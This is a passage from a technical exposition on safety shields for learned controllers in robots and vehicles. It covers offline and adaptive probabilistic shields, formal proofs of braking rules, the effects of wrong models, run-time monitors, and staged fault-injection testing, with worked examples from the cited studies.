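The developers may already have recordings from the site, perhaps from an older controller or people driving the vehicles. *Offline* reinforcement learning trains a controller on such recordings alone, without trial and error. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the shield from the same recordings.

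For each action in each state, their method counts how often each outcome followed. It then puts a margin of error around each estimated probability:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

n is the number of times the recordings contain that action in that state, and δ is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the margin. The researchers allow a 10% chance that at least one interval in the model is wrong and divide it equally among all the transitions, so with 1,000 transitions, δ is 1 in 10,000.

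The shield then calculates each action's risk using the worst-case probabilities within these intervals. Suppose a vehicle taking a corner at speed skids in 2% of the recordings, every skid ends in a collision, and the shield allows a risk of up to 5%.

| Recorded corners | Estimated risk | Highest plausible risk | Does the shield allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 24% | no |
| 1,000 | 2% | 9% | no |
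| 10,000 | 2% | 4.2% | yes |

The shield blocks the corner until it has about 5,500 recordings, even though the action is acceptable. The margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes four times as much data.

#### Results on four simulated tasks

Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to two existing methods for offline learning. One of them follows the recorded controller's behaviour where data are scarce, which makes sense only if that behaviour is safe, so they also applied the shield to the recorded controller. They tested each method on four tasks, with 1,000 runs for each setting, and repeated the tests with datasets of different sizes.

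The shield helped most when there was little data. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well. The shield's advantage was greatest in the largest task, a maze with two randomly moving ghosts and about 118,000 states. In that task, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size.

Controllers trained with a shield sometimes stayed safe without completing their task. When trained on small datasets to cross a frozen lake with holes in the ice, they avoided the holes but never reached the other side. Unshielded controllers also failed to cross, and they took unsafe actions. In a set of randomly generated worlds, even the shielded methods had slightly negative average rewards at first, which means some runs ended in a trap. Many actions in those worlds carried some risk, so avoiding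 all of it may have been impossible.

The recorded controllers were also poor. In three tasks they were an equal mix of a reasonable strategy and random moves, and in the fourth they were 95% random. A company's existing controller would normally be much better, leaving less for the shield to improve.

The method requires developers to specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. Its guarantee also covers only the error from having few recordings. If the simulator models a dry floor and the real floor is wet, a million simulated recordings will produce a narrow interval around an incorrect estimate. For early deployment, a few hundred recordings from the real site can therefore be more useful than a million simulated ones, even though they give a much wider interval.

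### A shield that learns while the controller learns

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start without any recordings. The controller learns by trial and error while the software counts the outcomes of its actions and recalculates the shield after every 1,000 training runs. As the intervals around the estimated outcome probabilities narrow, the shield can allow more actions.

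The researchers tested this on five simulated tasks, repeating each one 100 times. In most tasks, the adaptive shield had about as many safety violations during training as a shield given the true probabilities from the start. The table shows how the finished controllers performed in two of the tasks. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward. In "gravity", it has to collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in.

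| Task | Shield | Average reward | Probability of an unsafe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | none | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Crossroads | adaptive | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | none | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Gravity | adaptive | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Gravity | true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The unshielded controllers received a penalty for unsafe runs in training, but the more frequent rewards outweighed it. The adaptive shield prevented most of the harm. In the gravity task, though, the controller with the adaptive shield earned less than half as much as the one whose shield had the true probabilities, at about the same risk, because the adaptive shield had to learn the model.

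The shield must also calculate risk over enough future steps. In the crossroads task, shields that calculated it over 75 steps or fewer let the controller take the risky road, with the same 40.1% chance of an unsafe run as with no shield. In the gravity task, extending the calculation from 6 to 200 steps cut the risk from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

#### When caution prevents learning

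When a shield blocks an action, it never receives the data that might show the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues found that this can make a strict shield less safe. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the controller found an imperfect route early on. The software collected plenty of data about that route, so its intervals narrowed and its risk appeared lower. Other routes kept wide intervals, so they looked dangerous and the shield steered the controller away from them, even if one of them was safer. The finished controller had an 8.3% chance of an unsafe run, although the shield's limit was 5%.

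The limit didn't hold because the shield often found no action that met it, and then allowed the actions with nearly the lowest estimated risk. Before the first update, this happened most of the time in every task, because without data the estimated risk of almost every action is above the limit. Starting strict is therefore not enough. The layer also needs an action known to be safe without data, such as standing still, and the simulated aircraft had no such option.

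To keep collecting data, the researchers let the controller take a random action on 5% of steps without checking it against the shield. When they limited these random actions to those the shield permitted, the controller stopped exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and it earned less reward in two of the tasks. Skipping the check is harmless in a simulator, but a warehouse vehicle that takes ten actions a second would make an unchecked random move every two seconds on average. This part of the method therefore can't be used on a vehicle that operates around people.

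More frequent updates didn't reliably help. With an update every 250 runs instead of every 2,000, the risk rose from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task but fell from 8.2% to zero in the gravity task. The default version drops the statistical guarantee so that its intervals narrow faster. In a version with the guarantee, the intervals sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

### Widening the safe set only after a check

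In Brorholt and colleagues' method, each update takes effect immediately. A more careful approach is to test a larger safe set on new data before using it.

New data is needed because a search through many options also finds some that passed by luck. Suppose engineers will accept a failure rate of 1% and consider 100 ways to relax the limits, all of which actually fail in 3% of trials. With 100 trials each, about five options will have no failures. All five would pass again if the engineers reused the old trials, but with 100 new trials each, the chance that at least one passes again is only about 20%.

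*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. It requires an initial safe set and a list of actions that are very likely to keep the system inside that set. The learned controller runs within these limits while the software collects a "grow" dataset. The software calculates a larger set from this data but does not use it yet. It then collects a separate "certification" dataset, starting from fresh conditions and choosing actions by a fixed rule.

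The software uses the certification data only to test the proposed set and to list its safe actions. For each state in the set, it calculates a cautious estimate of the probability that the system can stay inside the set for the next N steps. The new set replaces the old one if this estimate is at least 1 − ε for every state, where ε is the accepted risk, and if the new set contains all of the old one. Otherwise the old limits stay in force.

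The guarantee applies to one proposed set at a time. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad set, the chance that at least one of ten tests does so could be as high as 50%. To keep the total at 5%, the engineers would have to limit each test to 0.5%, which takes more data. Hashimoto and colleagues also note that repeated updates on the same data have no guarantee without a separate certification argument.

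The certification runs need their own protection if they visit states outside the current safe set. For the warehouse vehicle, engineers could run them at night with foam obstacles. They can measure the brakes this way, but not how people behave around the vehicle.

The procedure only widens the set, because it rejects any proposal that leaves out part of the old one. But conditions can get worse, for example when the floor becomes wet or the brakes wear down, so an operator would need a second rule that narrows the limits. That rule should act at once, because a delay can lead to a collision, whereas waiting for strong evidence before widening the limits only sacrifices some speed.

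### When engineers can remove a shield

A shield that was useful during early training may later seem unnecessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* tested removing it after 1,000 training runs. In the "sudden" version, the researchers switched the shield off. In the "gradual" version, they applied it with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of safety violations across six simulated tasks, with 5,000 runs and at most one violation per run.

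| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

While the shield is fully active, the controller never gets data on the results of forbidden actions, so nothing trains it to avoid them. If the shield is then removed all at once, the controller has to learn by making mistakes. Gradual removal lets it make a few of these mistakes while the shield still blocks most of the others, so it learns to avoid them before it runs without the shield.

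The researchers suggest removing a shield when it is too cautious and the harm it prevents is unfortunate but not critical. A controller without a shield is also simpler to analyse. Five violations may be acceptable for a cleaning robot that bumps into chair legs, but not for a vehicle that could run somebody over. The controller has learned to avoid forbidden actions only in the kinds of states it visited in training, whereas the shield checks the action in any state its model covers. If a dangerous machine's limits are too strict, widening them after a check is safer than removing the shield.

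A low intervention rate is not a good reason to remove the safety layer. Suppose the layer prevents one serious collision per million kilometres. In a fleet that drives 20,000 km a day, it would prevent one every 50 days on average, and there would be a 55% chance that it prevented none in a given month.

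## Proving a safety layer correct, and what happens when its model is wrong

Serious collisions are rare, so counting them is a slow way to find out whether a safety layer works. A mathematical proof can cover rare situations as well as common ones, because it applies to every state in the system model. But it guarantees that the system never reaches a harmful state only if the model is right, the sensor errors stay within their stated bounds, and the specification lists every harmful state.

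*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that such a proof is about a mathematical model and applies to the real machine only as far as the model is adequate. Some conditions are hard to check. For example, the proof for Goodall and Belardinelli's Gaussian-process shield assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, and that skewness and similar features of the true distribution of states are small enough to ignore.

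### The proof obligations

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x with speed v, can accelerate at A or brake at B, and makes a new decision at least every T seconds. The safe set contains every state from which full braking stops the train in time:

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.

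The train may always brake. It may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The left side is the point where the train would stop if it accelerated for T seconds and then braked. A warehouse vehicle travelling at 4 m/s, with A and B both 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, would need a gap of 4.82 m before it could accelerate.

The safe set must not contain any harmful states. Here it doesn't, because v²/(2B) is never negative, so x can't be greater than e. Every state in the set must also have a permitted action, and braking is always permitted.

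A permitted action must then keep the train in the set until the next decision. If the train brakes for t seconds, the left side of the first condition becomes

x + vt − Bt²/2 + (v − Bt)²/(2B) = x + v²/(2B),

so its stopping point stays where it was. If the train accelerates, its stopping point moves forward, but the second condition ensures that it does not pass e within T seconds. A train that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, whatever the learned controller proposes.

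The running code must also implement this design, or the vehicle can crash even though the proof is correct. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's software takes 0.2 s per cycle instead of 0.1 s. With a gap of 4.82 m, the layer allows the vehicle to accelerate. By the next decision, the vehicle is travelling at 4.4 m/s and needs 4.84 m to stop, but it has only 3.98 m left. It hits the wall at about 1.9 m/s.

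A method called ModelPlex reduces this risk by automatically deriving the run-time check from the proved model, so no programmer has to translate it by hand. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains how the check completes the proof. Engineers first prove that every state the model can reach is safe. While the car is driving, the check then uses real measurements to test whether the model allows the step from the previous state to the current one. If it does, the proof covers the current state too.

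### Model checking, theorem proving and network verification

*Model checking* explores every reachable state of a finite model. For the drone on a three-column grid, a model checker would start in A1 or B1, follow every action the shield allows and every possible gust, and find eight reachable cells, none of which contains the building. If an engineer had mistakenly allowed "straight" in B3, the checker would return the path B1, B2, B3, C4, which ends in a crash.

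*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* generates the model automatically from a simulator. This avoids copying errors but makes it easier to overlook a hazard missing from the simulator. Model checking also requires rounding positions and speeds, and the same rounding left gaps in the guarantee of the shields for delayed sensor readings.

*Theorem proving* uses rules of logic to derive a result for all values at once. The train proof needs no grid and holds for every speed, position and positive braking rate. Engineers can write such proofs in KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step. A person usually has to propose the safe set and may have to guide the proof. In Feng and colleagues' four case studies, 27 of the 32 proof obligations needed no human help or only a trivial hint. An experienced user could prove the others in under an hour.

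*Verification of the neural controller* checks whether the network itself can ever choose a harmful action. Engineers specify a set of inputs, such as those with an obstacle close on the left, and a wrong response, such as turning left. The verifier either finds an input in the set that produces the wrong response or proves that there is none.

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues applied this method to a simple simulated navigation task. They trained more than 250 controllers and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. Rare failures can easily go unseen in 100 trials, since a controller that collides in 0.3% of runs has a 74% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision. The robot may also never encounter the unsafe inputs that the verifier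 found.

Verifying a neural network is an NP-complete problem, so checking can become impractically slow as networks grow. Corsi and colleagues say it isn't clear how to verify a large language model, and vision-language-action models usually contain one. A proof about the safety layer alone doesn't require verifying the network.

Engineers can also combine the two methods. A conventional shield prevented all collisions by the five controllers and changed only 5% to 11% of their actions, but checking every action made them 31 to 40 times slower. Corsi and colleagues therefore verify the controller first, then run the shield only for inputs where they could not prove the controller safe. This reduces computing time, but engineers must repeat the verification whenever they retrain the controller.

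### A correct proof with the wrong braking figure

Suppose a shield assumes that the warehouse vehicle can brake at 2 m/s². It allows the vehicle to travel at 4 m/s with a 4 m gap, because 4²/(2 × 2) = 4. If the brakes have worn and manage only 1 m/s², the vehicle needs 8 m to stop. After 4 m of full braking, its speed is

√(4² − 2 × 1 × 4) = √8, or about 2.8 m/s.

The vehicle hits the wall with half its original kinetic energy. The shield can't correct the mistake because the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can.

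More generally, if a vehicle travels at speed v with the smallest gap the shield allows, it hits the wall at

v × √(1 − true braking/assumed braking).

The square root means that even small errors matter.

| True braking | Distance needed from 4 m/s | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m/s² | 4.0 m | 0 |
| 1.98 m/s² | 4.04 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 1.80 m/s² | 4.4 m | 1.3 m/s |
| 1.50 m/s² | 5.3 m | 2.0 m/s |
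| 1.00 m/s² | 8.0 m | 2.8 m/s |

An error of 1% in the braking figure leaves the vehicle with 10% of its speed when it reaches the wall.

#### The outdated-shield experiment

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested outdated shields in simulation. A vehicle had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles, with new random positions in each run. The learned controller chose how hard to accelerate or brake and how fast to turn. For each obstacle, a barrier-function filter required the remaining distance to be at least

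mv²/(2F),

where m is the vehicle's mass, F its maximum braking force and v its speed towards the obstacle.

The researchers trained five controllers with the shield in place, using a mass of 1 and maximum braking and accelerating forces of 2. They then tested the controllers with braking and accelerating forces from 0.5 to 3.5 and masses from 0.4 to 1.6, running each controller 100 times per setting.

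With the original shield, collisions occurred mainly at low braking forces and high masses, as the formula predicts. Reducing the braking force from 2 to 0.5 quadruples the stopping distance, and a mass of 1.6 multiplies it by 1.6. When the researchers gave the shield the new values, the collisions disappeared across the whole range. The controllers were the same in both tests, so the shield's outdated values caused the collisions.

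The correction affected how well the vehicle did its task. At low braking forces, the updated shield required longer distances and intervened more often. At high braking forces, it allowed shorter distances, and the vehicle reached its goal more often. Stolz and colleagues also tried training the controllers for another 200,000 steps with the updated shield, or retraining them from scratch for 2 million. Both improved performance when the vehicle could accelerate harder than before, but made little difference in many other settings. They attribute the small differences partly to the vehicle's simplicity and expect larger effects in more complex systems.

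The experiment had no random disturbances, and the simulator supplied the exact new mass and forces. Stolz and colleagues' software does something similar for a real design. It links the shield to the other engineering models, so a recorded change, such as a heavier battery, updates the shield automatically. If the brakes wear down gradually, though, someone has to measure the wear before the software can update the shield.

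### Allowing for the worst case

The simplest remedy for a wrong model is to prove the layer safe for the worst value that engineers expect. For example, if the brakes haven't been measured in a new warehouse, the proof should assume the weakest braking that engineers expect there.

This works well for small uncertainties. A fixed shield that covers every combination of mass and braking force in Stolz and colleagues' ranges would have to assume a mass of 1.6 and a force of 0.5, which gives braking of about 0.31 m/s². A vehicle travelling at 4 m/s would then need a gap of 25.6 m, even when it could stop in 4 m. Engineers therefore choose narrower bounds, and *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not cover abrupt changes beyond those bounds.

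### Monitoring the model while the system runs

A run-time monitor checks whether the system still behaves as the model predicts. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes one that tests whether the current measurements could have followed from the previous ones under the model. If they couldn't, the robot switches to a fallback action. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), such a monitor detects a departure from the model at the earliest possible measurement, and the model guarantees that the system can still recover if the fallback starts at once.

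That guarantee is less helpful if the fault is in the fallback itself. As with a wet floor, a monitor can't detect worn brakes until the vehicle uses them. If the vehicle first brakes when it is 4 m from the wall, even an immediate alarm comes too late.

Sensor errors delay detection further. Suppose speed readings can be wrong by up to 0.4 m/s. The predicted speed starts from one reading and the monitor compares it with another, so the two speeds can differ by up to 0.8 m/s even if the brakes work perfectly. If the brakes deliver 1 m/s² instead of 2, the difference takes 0.8 s to exceed that amount, and the vehicle travels 2.9 m in that time. A test stop in an open area at the start of each shift would reveal the fault safely, but it would need repeating after any large change in load.

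#### Testing a learned safety certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical monitor for systems with random disturbances. The monitor tests a learned function B, which assigns higher values to more dangerous states. A starting value of 0.01 guarantees at least a 99% chance that the system will never leave the safe set, but only if B does not rise on average from one step to the next.

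The monitor works like a gambler betting that B will rise. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

1 + λ × (change in B),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the result is available. If the promise is valid, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the run lasts. An alarm at 20 therefore limits false alarms to 5% of runs, without any calibration data.

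The monitor can still raise the alarm too late. λ can be at most 1/B to keep the score from becoming negative, so if B rises steadily from 0.01, the score can't reach 20 until B is at least 0.2. If B starts at 0.1, it would have to rise to at least 2. The guarantee is already meaningless at B = 1, so the system may leave the safe set before the alarm.

Lowering the threshold early in the run can trigger the alarm sooner, but it loosens the limit on false alarms. In one of Cao and colleagues' settings for 400-step runs, a nominal 5% limit would rise to about 14%. They also stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of harm. In a test with a vision-language-action model, using the alarm to trigger a fixed intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs. The calculations averaged 0.43 ms per step.

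#### Planning the response

*Physical AI* warns that one sensing, model or timing fault can invalidate both the decision to allow an action and the fallback. For example, if the safety layer's braking figure is wrong, its plan for an emergency stop is wrong too.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a signal, a threshold, a response, a deadline and a responsible person for each assumption. For the warehouse brakes, the signal could be wheel speed and the threshold a measured braking rate of 1.9 m/s². If braking falls below that rate, the layer could lower the speed limit before the vehicle next enters an aisle, and a technician could be responsible for checking the brakes. The threshold must also leave a margin above the braking rate that the layer assumes when it calculates gaps. If the layer acts only below 1.9 m/s², it should not assume the full 2 m/s².

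### Shields that adapt to changed conditions

An adaptive shield corrects its own model instead of only raising an alarm. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version on a simulated frozen lake, a grid of 100 squares with 16 holes. For the first 350 runs, the robot moved one square per action. Then the ice became slippery and the robot moved two, so the shield's predictions were wrong.

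The shield keeps the robot away from squares near the holes, using a buffer as wide as the latest prediction error. Meanwhile, the software collects 1,000 steps of data and retrains the model. The buffer disappears when the predictions are reliable again. The table shows averages over 50 trials of 700 runs each.

| Method | Unsafe states reached |
|---|---|
| No shield | 0.77% |
| Shield that only retrains its model | 0.0156% |
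| Shield that also widens its margins | 0.00179% |

The wider margins prevented almost 90% of the unsafe states that remained with the ordinary shield. Like Cao and Bansal's filter, they can't help until a prediction has failed. In two of the 50 trials, the robot never recovered after the ice returned to normal. Its model was so poor that it kept entering unsafe states, where it collected no useful data for correcting the model.

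Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, avoid retraining a network during the run. Before deployment, they train several networks g₁ to g_k that each describe a basic pattern of motion. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_kg_k(s, a),

and adjusts only the weights b to fit recent movements. The weights therefore reflect hidden properties such as friction and mass. The shield adds a margin based on recent prediction errors, compares several actions suggested by the controller, and chooses among the safest that pass.

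The researchers trained two simulated robots on four tasks, with values for gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping between 0.3 and 1.7. They then tested values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles. The version that combined the shield with safety-focused training was consistently among the best at balancing reward and safety, even though the six competing methods received the true hidden values. It increased running time by about 5% to 45%.

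This method has a much weaker guarantee than the train proof. It assumes that a safe action is always available and that the error margins are correct for a chosen share of steps, which was 98% in the experiments. Even then, it only limits unsafe steps to an average of at most 2%, or 20 in a run of 1,000. It also needs earlier data, which in the experiments came from 1,000 recorded runs. Kwon and colleagues warn that people may trust the shield too much in conditions those data cover poorly.

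### Proving the shield for a whole range of models

Feng and colleagues combine adaptation with a proof. They treat unknown quantities as symbols and prove the shield safe for every value within the current bounds. As the software takes measurements, it narrows the bounds and inserts the new ones into the same formula, so nobody has to repeat the proof.

In one version of the train example, a command u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If θ is at least θ_low and φ is at most φ_high, full braking is guaranteed to slow the train by at least

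θ_low × B − φ_high.

For the warehouse vehicle with B = 2 m/s², suppose θ_low starts at 0.55 and φ_high at 0.1. The guaranteed braking is 1 m/s², so the vehicle needs an 8 m gap at 4 m/s. If measurements raise θ_low to 0.85, the guaranteed braking rises to 1.6 m/s² and the gap falls to 5 m.

Measurements contain noise, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The software deducts that chance from a fixed risk budget, which was 1 in 10 million per run in most of the experiments. When too little of the budget remains for another update, the shield keeps its current bounds. The learned controller can help decide how many measurements to combine, but only before it sees their values, because otherwise it could select only the favourable ones.

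The table compares simulated controllers without a shield, with a fixed shield and with an adaptive one. The rewards are from tests after training, and all figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
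| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes, during training or afterwards. The adaptive shield also recovered much of the reward lost with the fixed shield. In the bridge task, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. With the fixed shield, it could never use what it saw to cross.

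The proof still depends on the form of the model. Braking must follow the assumed straight-line relationship, and the measurement noise must have the assumed distribution. In the version with θ and φ, both must also stay constant, because the software only tightens their bounds. If the brakes overheat halfway through a shift, the shield will keep using a bound that is no longer true. Engineers can allow for gradual change by including it in the model. Feng and colleagues do this for a track whose slope varies, by loosening the bound as the train moves away from the last measurement. To do so, they have to assume a maximum rate of change.

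### When the rule itself is wrong

A safety layer can have an accurate model and flawless code and still enforce the wrong rule. Suppose the rule is that the vehicle's body must never touch a rack, but the vehicle is carrying a pipe that sticks out half a metre in front. The layer can stop the body 10 cm from the rack, as specified, after the pipe has hit the rack. A proof won't reveal this mistake, because it uses the same definition of harm as the layer.

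*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep the system out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. If the vision system mistakes a person lying on the floor for a plastic sheet that is safe to drive over, the shield will apply the rule for plastic sheets. The shield also can't protect against a harmful state that nobody has marked as harmful. The closed freeway lanes that Waymo's cars entered may be an example.

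Rules can also leave out what the machine is supposed to achieve. A vehicle that never moves satisfies "never hit anything". "Eventually deliver the package" is a *liveness* property, a rule that no finite delay can violate. A shield can't enforce such a rule just by blocking bad actions, though it can keep a drone from using so much battery that delivery becomes impossible. A deadline, such as "deliver within 30 minutes", turns the goal into a safety property that the shield can check.

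However, a deadline can conflict with the collision rule. If a person blocks the only aisle for 31 minutes, no action satisfies both. Engineers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority. If they choose the deadline, a correct layer will drive the vehicle into the person.

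## Testing a safety layer by trials and injected faults

A proof can't show that the real brakes match the model or that the rules cover every kind of harm, so engineers also have to test the safety layer. They usually start with simulated runs, which are cheaper, and finish with real ones. Changing one thing at a time lets them trace each failure to its cause.

### The order of the tests

The campaign begins with pairs of simulated runs, one with the layer off and one with it on. Both runs in a pair have the same starting position, obstacles and random numbers. Suppose 1,000 pairs give these results:

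| | No crash with the layer on | Crash with the layer on |
|---|---|---|
| No crash with the layer off | 925 | 5 |
| Crash with the layer off | 60 | 10 |

The crash rate falls from 7% to 1.5%. The paired runs also show five crashes that happened only with the layer on, perhaps because the layer braked so sharply that the vehicle behind could not stop in time. Two unrelated batches of runs would not have shown that these crashes happened only with the layer on.

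A safety layer can make a controller less safe. In one task from *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), a filter trained in advance lowered the share of safe runs from 57.8% to 18.2%, while a version that kept adapting to the controller and its surroundings raised it to 80.2%.

The two runs in a pair diverge as soon as the layer intervenes. If the layer brakes needlessly near the start of a trip, the vehicle may never meet the hazard that caused the crash in the other run, and the layer is credited with preventing a crash that was avoided by luck. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, avoided this problem in a driving simulator by recording each trip without the layer and then replaying the controller's exact actions. The layer could raise alerts throughout the replay,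 but it could brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Any earlier alert counted as a false alarm. This method isolates the layer's effect on one crash, but it doesn't count any crashes that needless braking would cause.

The next step is to inject one fault at a time. The table gives examples for a warehouse vehicle whose safety layer is designed for gap errors of up to 0.5 m, readings up to 0.5 s old, and braking of at least 2 m/s².

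| Fault | Within the layer's limits | Beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen state | a new type of rack | a pipe hanging above the scanner's beam |
| Noise | gap wrong by up to 0.3 m | gap wrong by up to 1 m |
| Dropout | no readings for 0.3 s | no readings for 2 s |
| Delay | readings 0.4 s late | readings 0.8 s late |
| Changed dynamics | braking of 2.1 m/s² | braking of 1 m/s² |

If the layer has a proof, the proof covers the tests in the middle column, so even one violation there means there is a mistake in the software, the model or the test itself. The tests in the last column measure how bad the outcome is when an assumption fails, such as whether the vehicle grazes the wall or hits it at 2 m/s.

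Engineers also have to choose where to inject the fault. Noise in the controller's camera images tests whether the layer can correct the controller's errors, while noise in the layer's own scanner tests the layer's error margin. If both components use the same sensor, engineers have to inject the fault into both at once.

Chen and Nan (2026) followed part of this sequence in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*. They first tested a simulated robot in a maze with and without a learned safety layer. In one later test they added a wall that was absent during training, and in another they briefly forced the robot to move at a set velocity. In the standard tests in their larger maze, the layer cut the share of runs with a collision from 65% to 41%.

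#### Combining faults

A vehicle can pass every single-fault test and still fail when two faults occur together. At 4 m/s with readings half a second old, the warehouse vehicle needs a reported gap of 6 m to stop in time. If the engineers add a 1 m margin, it brakes at 7 m. It then passes a test with the delay raised to 0.7 s, which requires 6.8 m, and a test with braking reduced to 1.7 m/s², which requires 6.7 m. With both faults it needs 7.5 m, so it hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

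The number of tests grows quickly when faults are combined. With five faults, each at three strengths, there are 15 tests of single faults, 90 of pairs, and 1,023 in total for all combinations. At 500 runs per test, the pairs require 45,000 runs and the full set more than half a million. A practical compromise is to test all the pairs in simulation and only those larger combinations with a common cause. For example, rain can add noise to a scanner's readings and make the ground slippery at the same time.

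#### From simulation to supervised use

Engineers repeat a few of these tests on the real vehicle, starting with low speeds and foam obstacles. The last stage is supervised field use. The layer can first run in the background while a person drives, so that the engineers can count how often it would have intervened. This is an easy way to find needless interventions, but it can't show whether the necessary ones would have worked.

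While the learned controller drives, a supervisor stays ready to stop the vehicle. Engineers should replay each stop in simulation, because a supervisor who reacts quickly can hide a hazard that the safety layer missed.

### What each measure leaves out

A test that measures only task success can miss frequent collisions. Chen and Nan gave a simulated robot arm 150 versions of a task in which it had to move an object past a wall. Without the safety layer, the arm completed 90% of them, but only 6% of the runs were free of collisions. With the layer, it completed 95%, and about 87% of the runs were collision-free.

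The simulator's own rules can also hide collisions. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham and Luong (2026) studied robots that follow written directions through a building. Tests of these robots commonly let them slide along an obstacle after hitting it, so a collision does little to hinder them. When Pham and Luong made collisions block the robot instead, adding a safety layer cut the number of steps with a collision by 62% to 98% across five controllers and raised their success rates by 7 to 29 percentage points.

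Violations can fall because the robot gets less done. *CarryOn* (2026) compares two safety layers on the same vision-language-action model. Violations occurred in 42.0% of runs with the older layer and 17.2% with the newer one, but the share of runs that completed the task without a violation rose only from 12.3% to 14.8%. The share that neither broke a rule nor finished the task therefore rose from about 46% to 68%.

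The number of violations also depends on how a violation is defined. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that a shield reduced collisions from 65.6% of runs to 27.3%. If only runs with a recorded contact between the robot and the hazard are counted, the drop is from 53.9% to 13.2%. Task success hardly changed, at 62.9% without the shield and 61.4% with it, but the share of runs that succeeded without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. This combined measure is a good headline figure because a controller can't easily raise it by standing still or by ignoring collisions, but it doesn't show why the other runs failed.

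Zhong and colleagues report several measures side by side, from 600 simulated runs per version.

| Version | Task success | Collisions | Got stuck | Actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Simple one-step check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| Full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 16% |
| Full shield, random choice of action | 31% | 7% | 22% | 15% |
| Full shield, learned ranking of actions | 62% | 3% | 9% | 14% |

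The full shield prevented most collisions, but the robot got stuck more often. Choosing actions at random caused fewer collisions than using no shield, so judging by collisions alone would favor a robot that usually failed. The three versions with the full shield rejected almost the same share of actions, but their success rates ranged from 31% to 62%.

#### Reading the intervention rate

A safety layer may rarely intervene because the controller rarely proposes anything dangerous, or because the layer fails to detect danger. To tell these apart, engineers can feed the layer actions they know are unsafe. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, replaced a wheeled robot's controller with a constant command to drive straight ahead at 0.75 m/s. In the examples they show, the layer stopped the robot for people crossing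 its path and steered it away from walls and other obstacles.

Even rare interventions can reduce task success. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, tested a shield on a simulated indoor robot controlled by a vision-language-action model. The shield replaced only 1.1% of actions and cut the violation rate from 2.7% to zero, but task success fell from 80.1% to 68.2%.

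Terrosi and colleagues separate missed hazards from needless interventions with two ratios:

coverage = crashes prevented by the layer / crashes without the layer,

false-alarm rate = false alarms / all steps that need no intervention.

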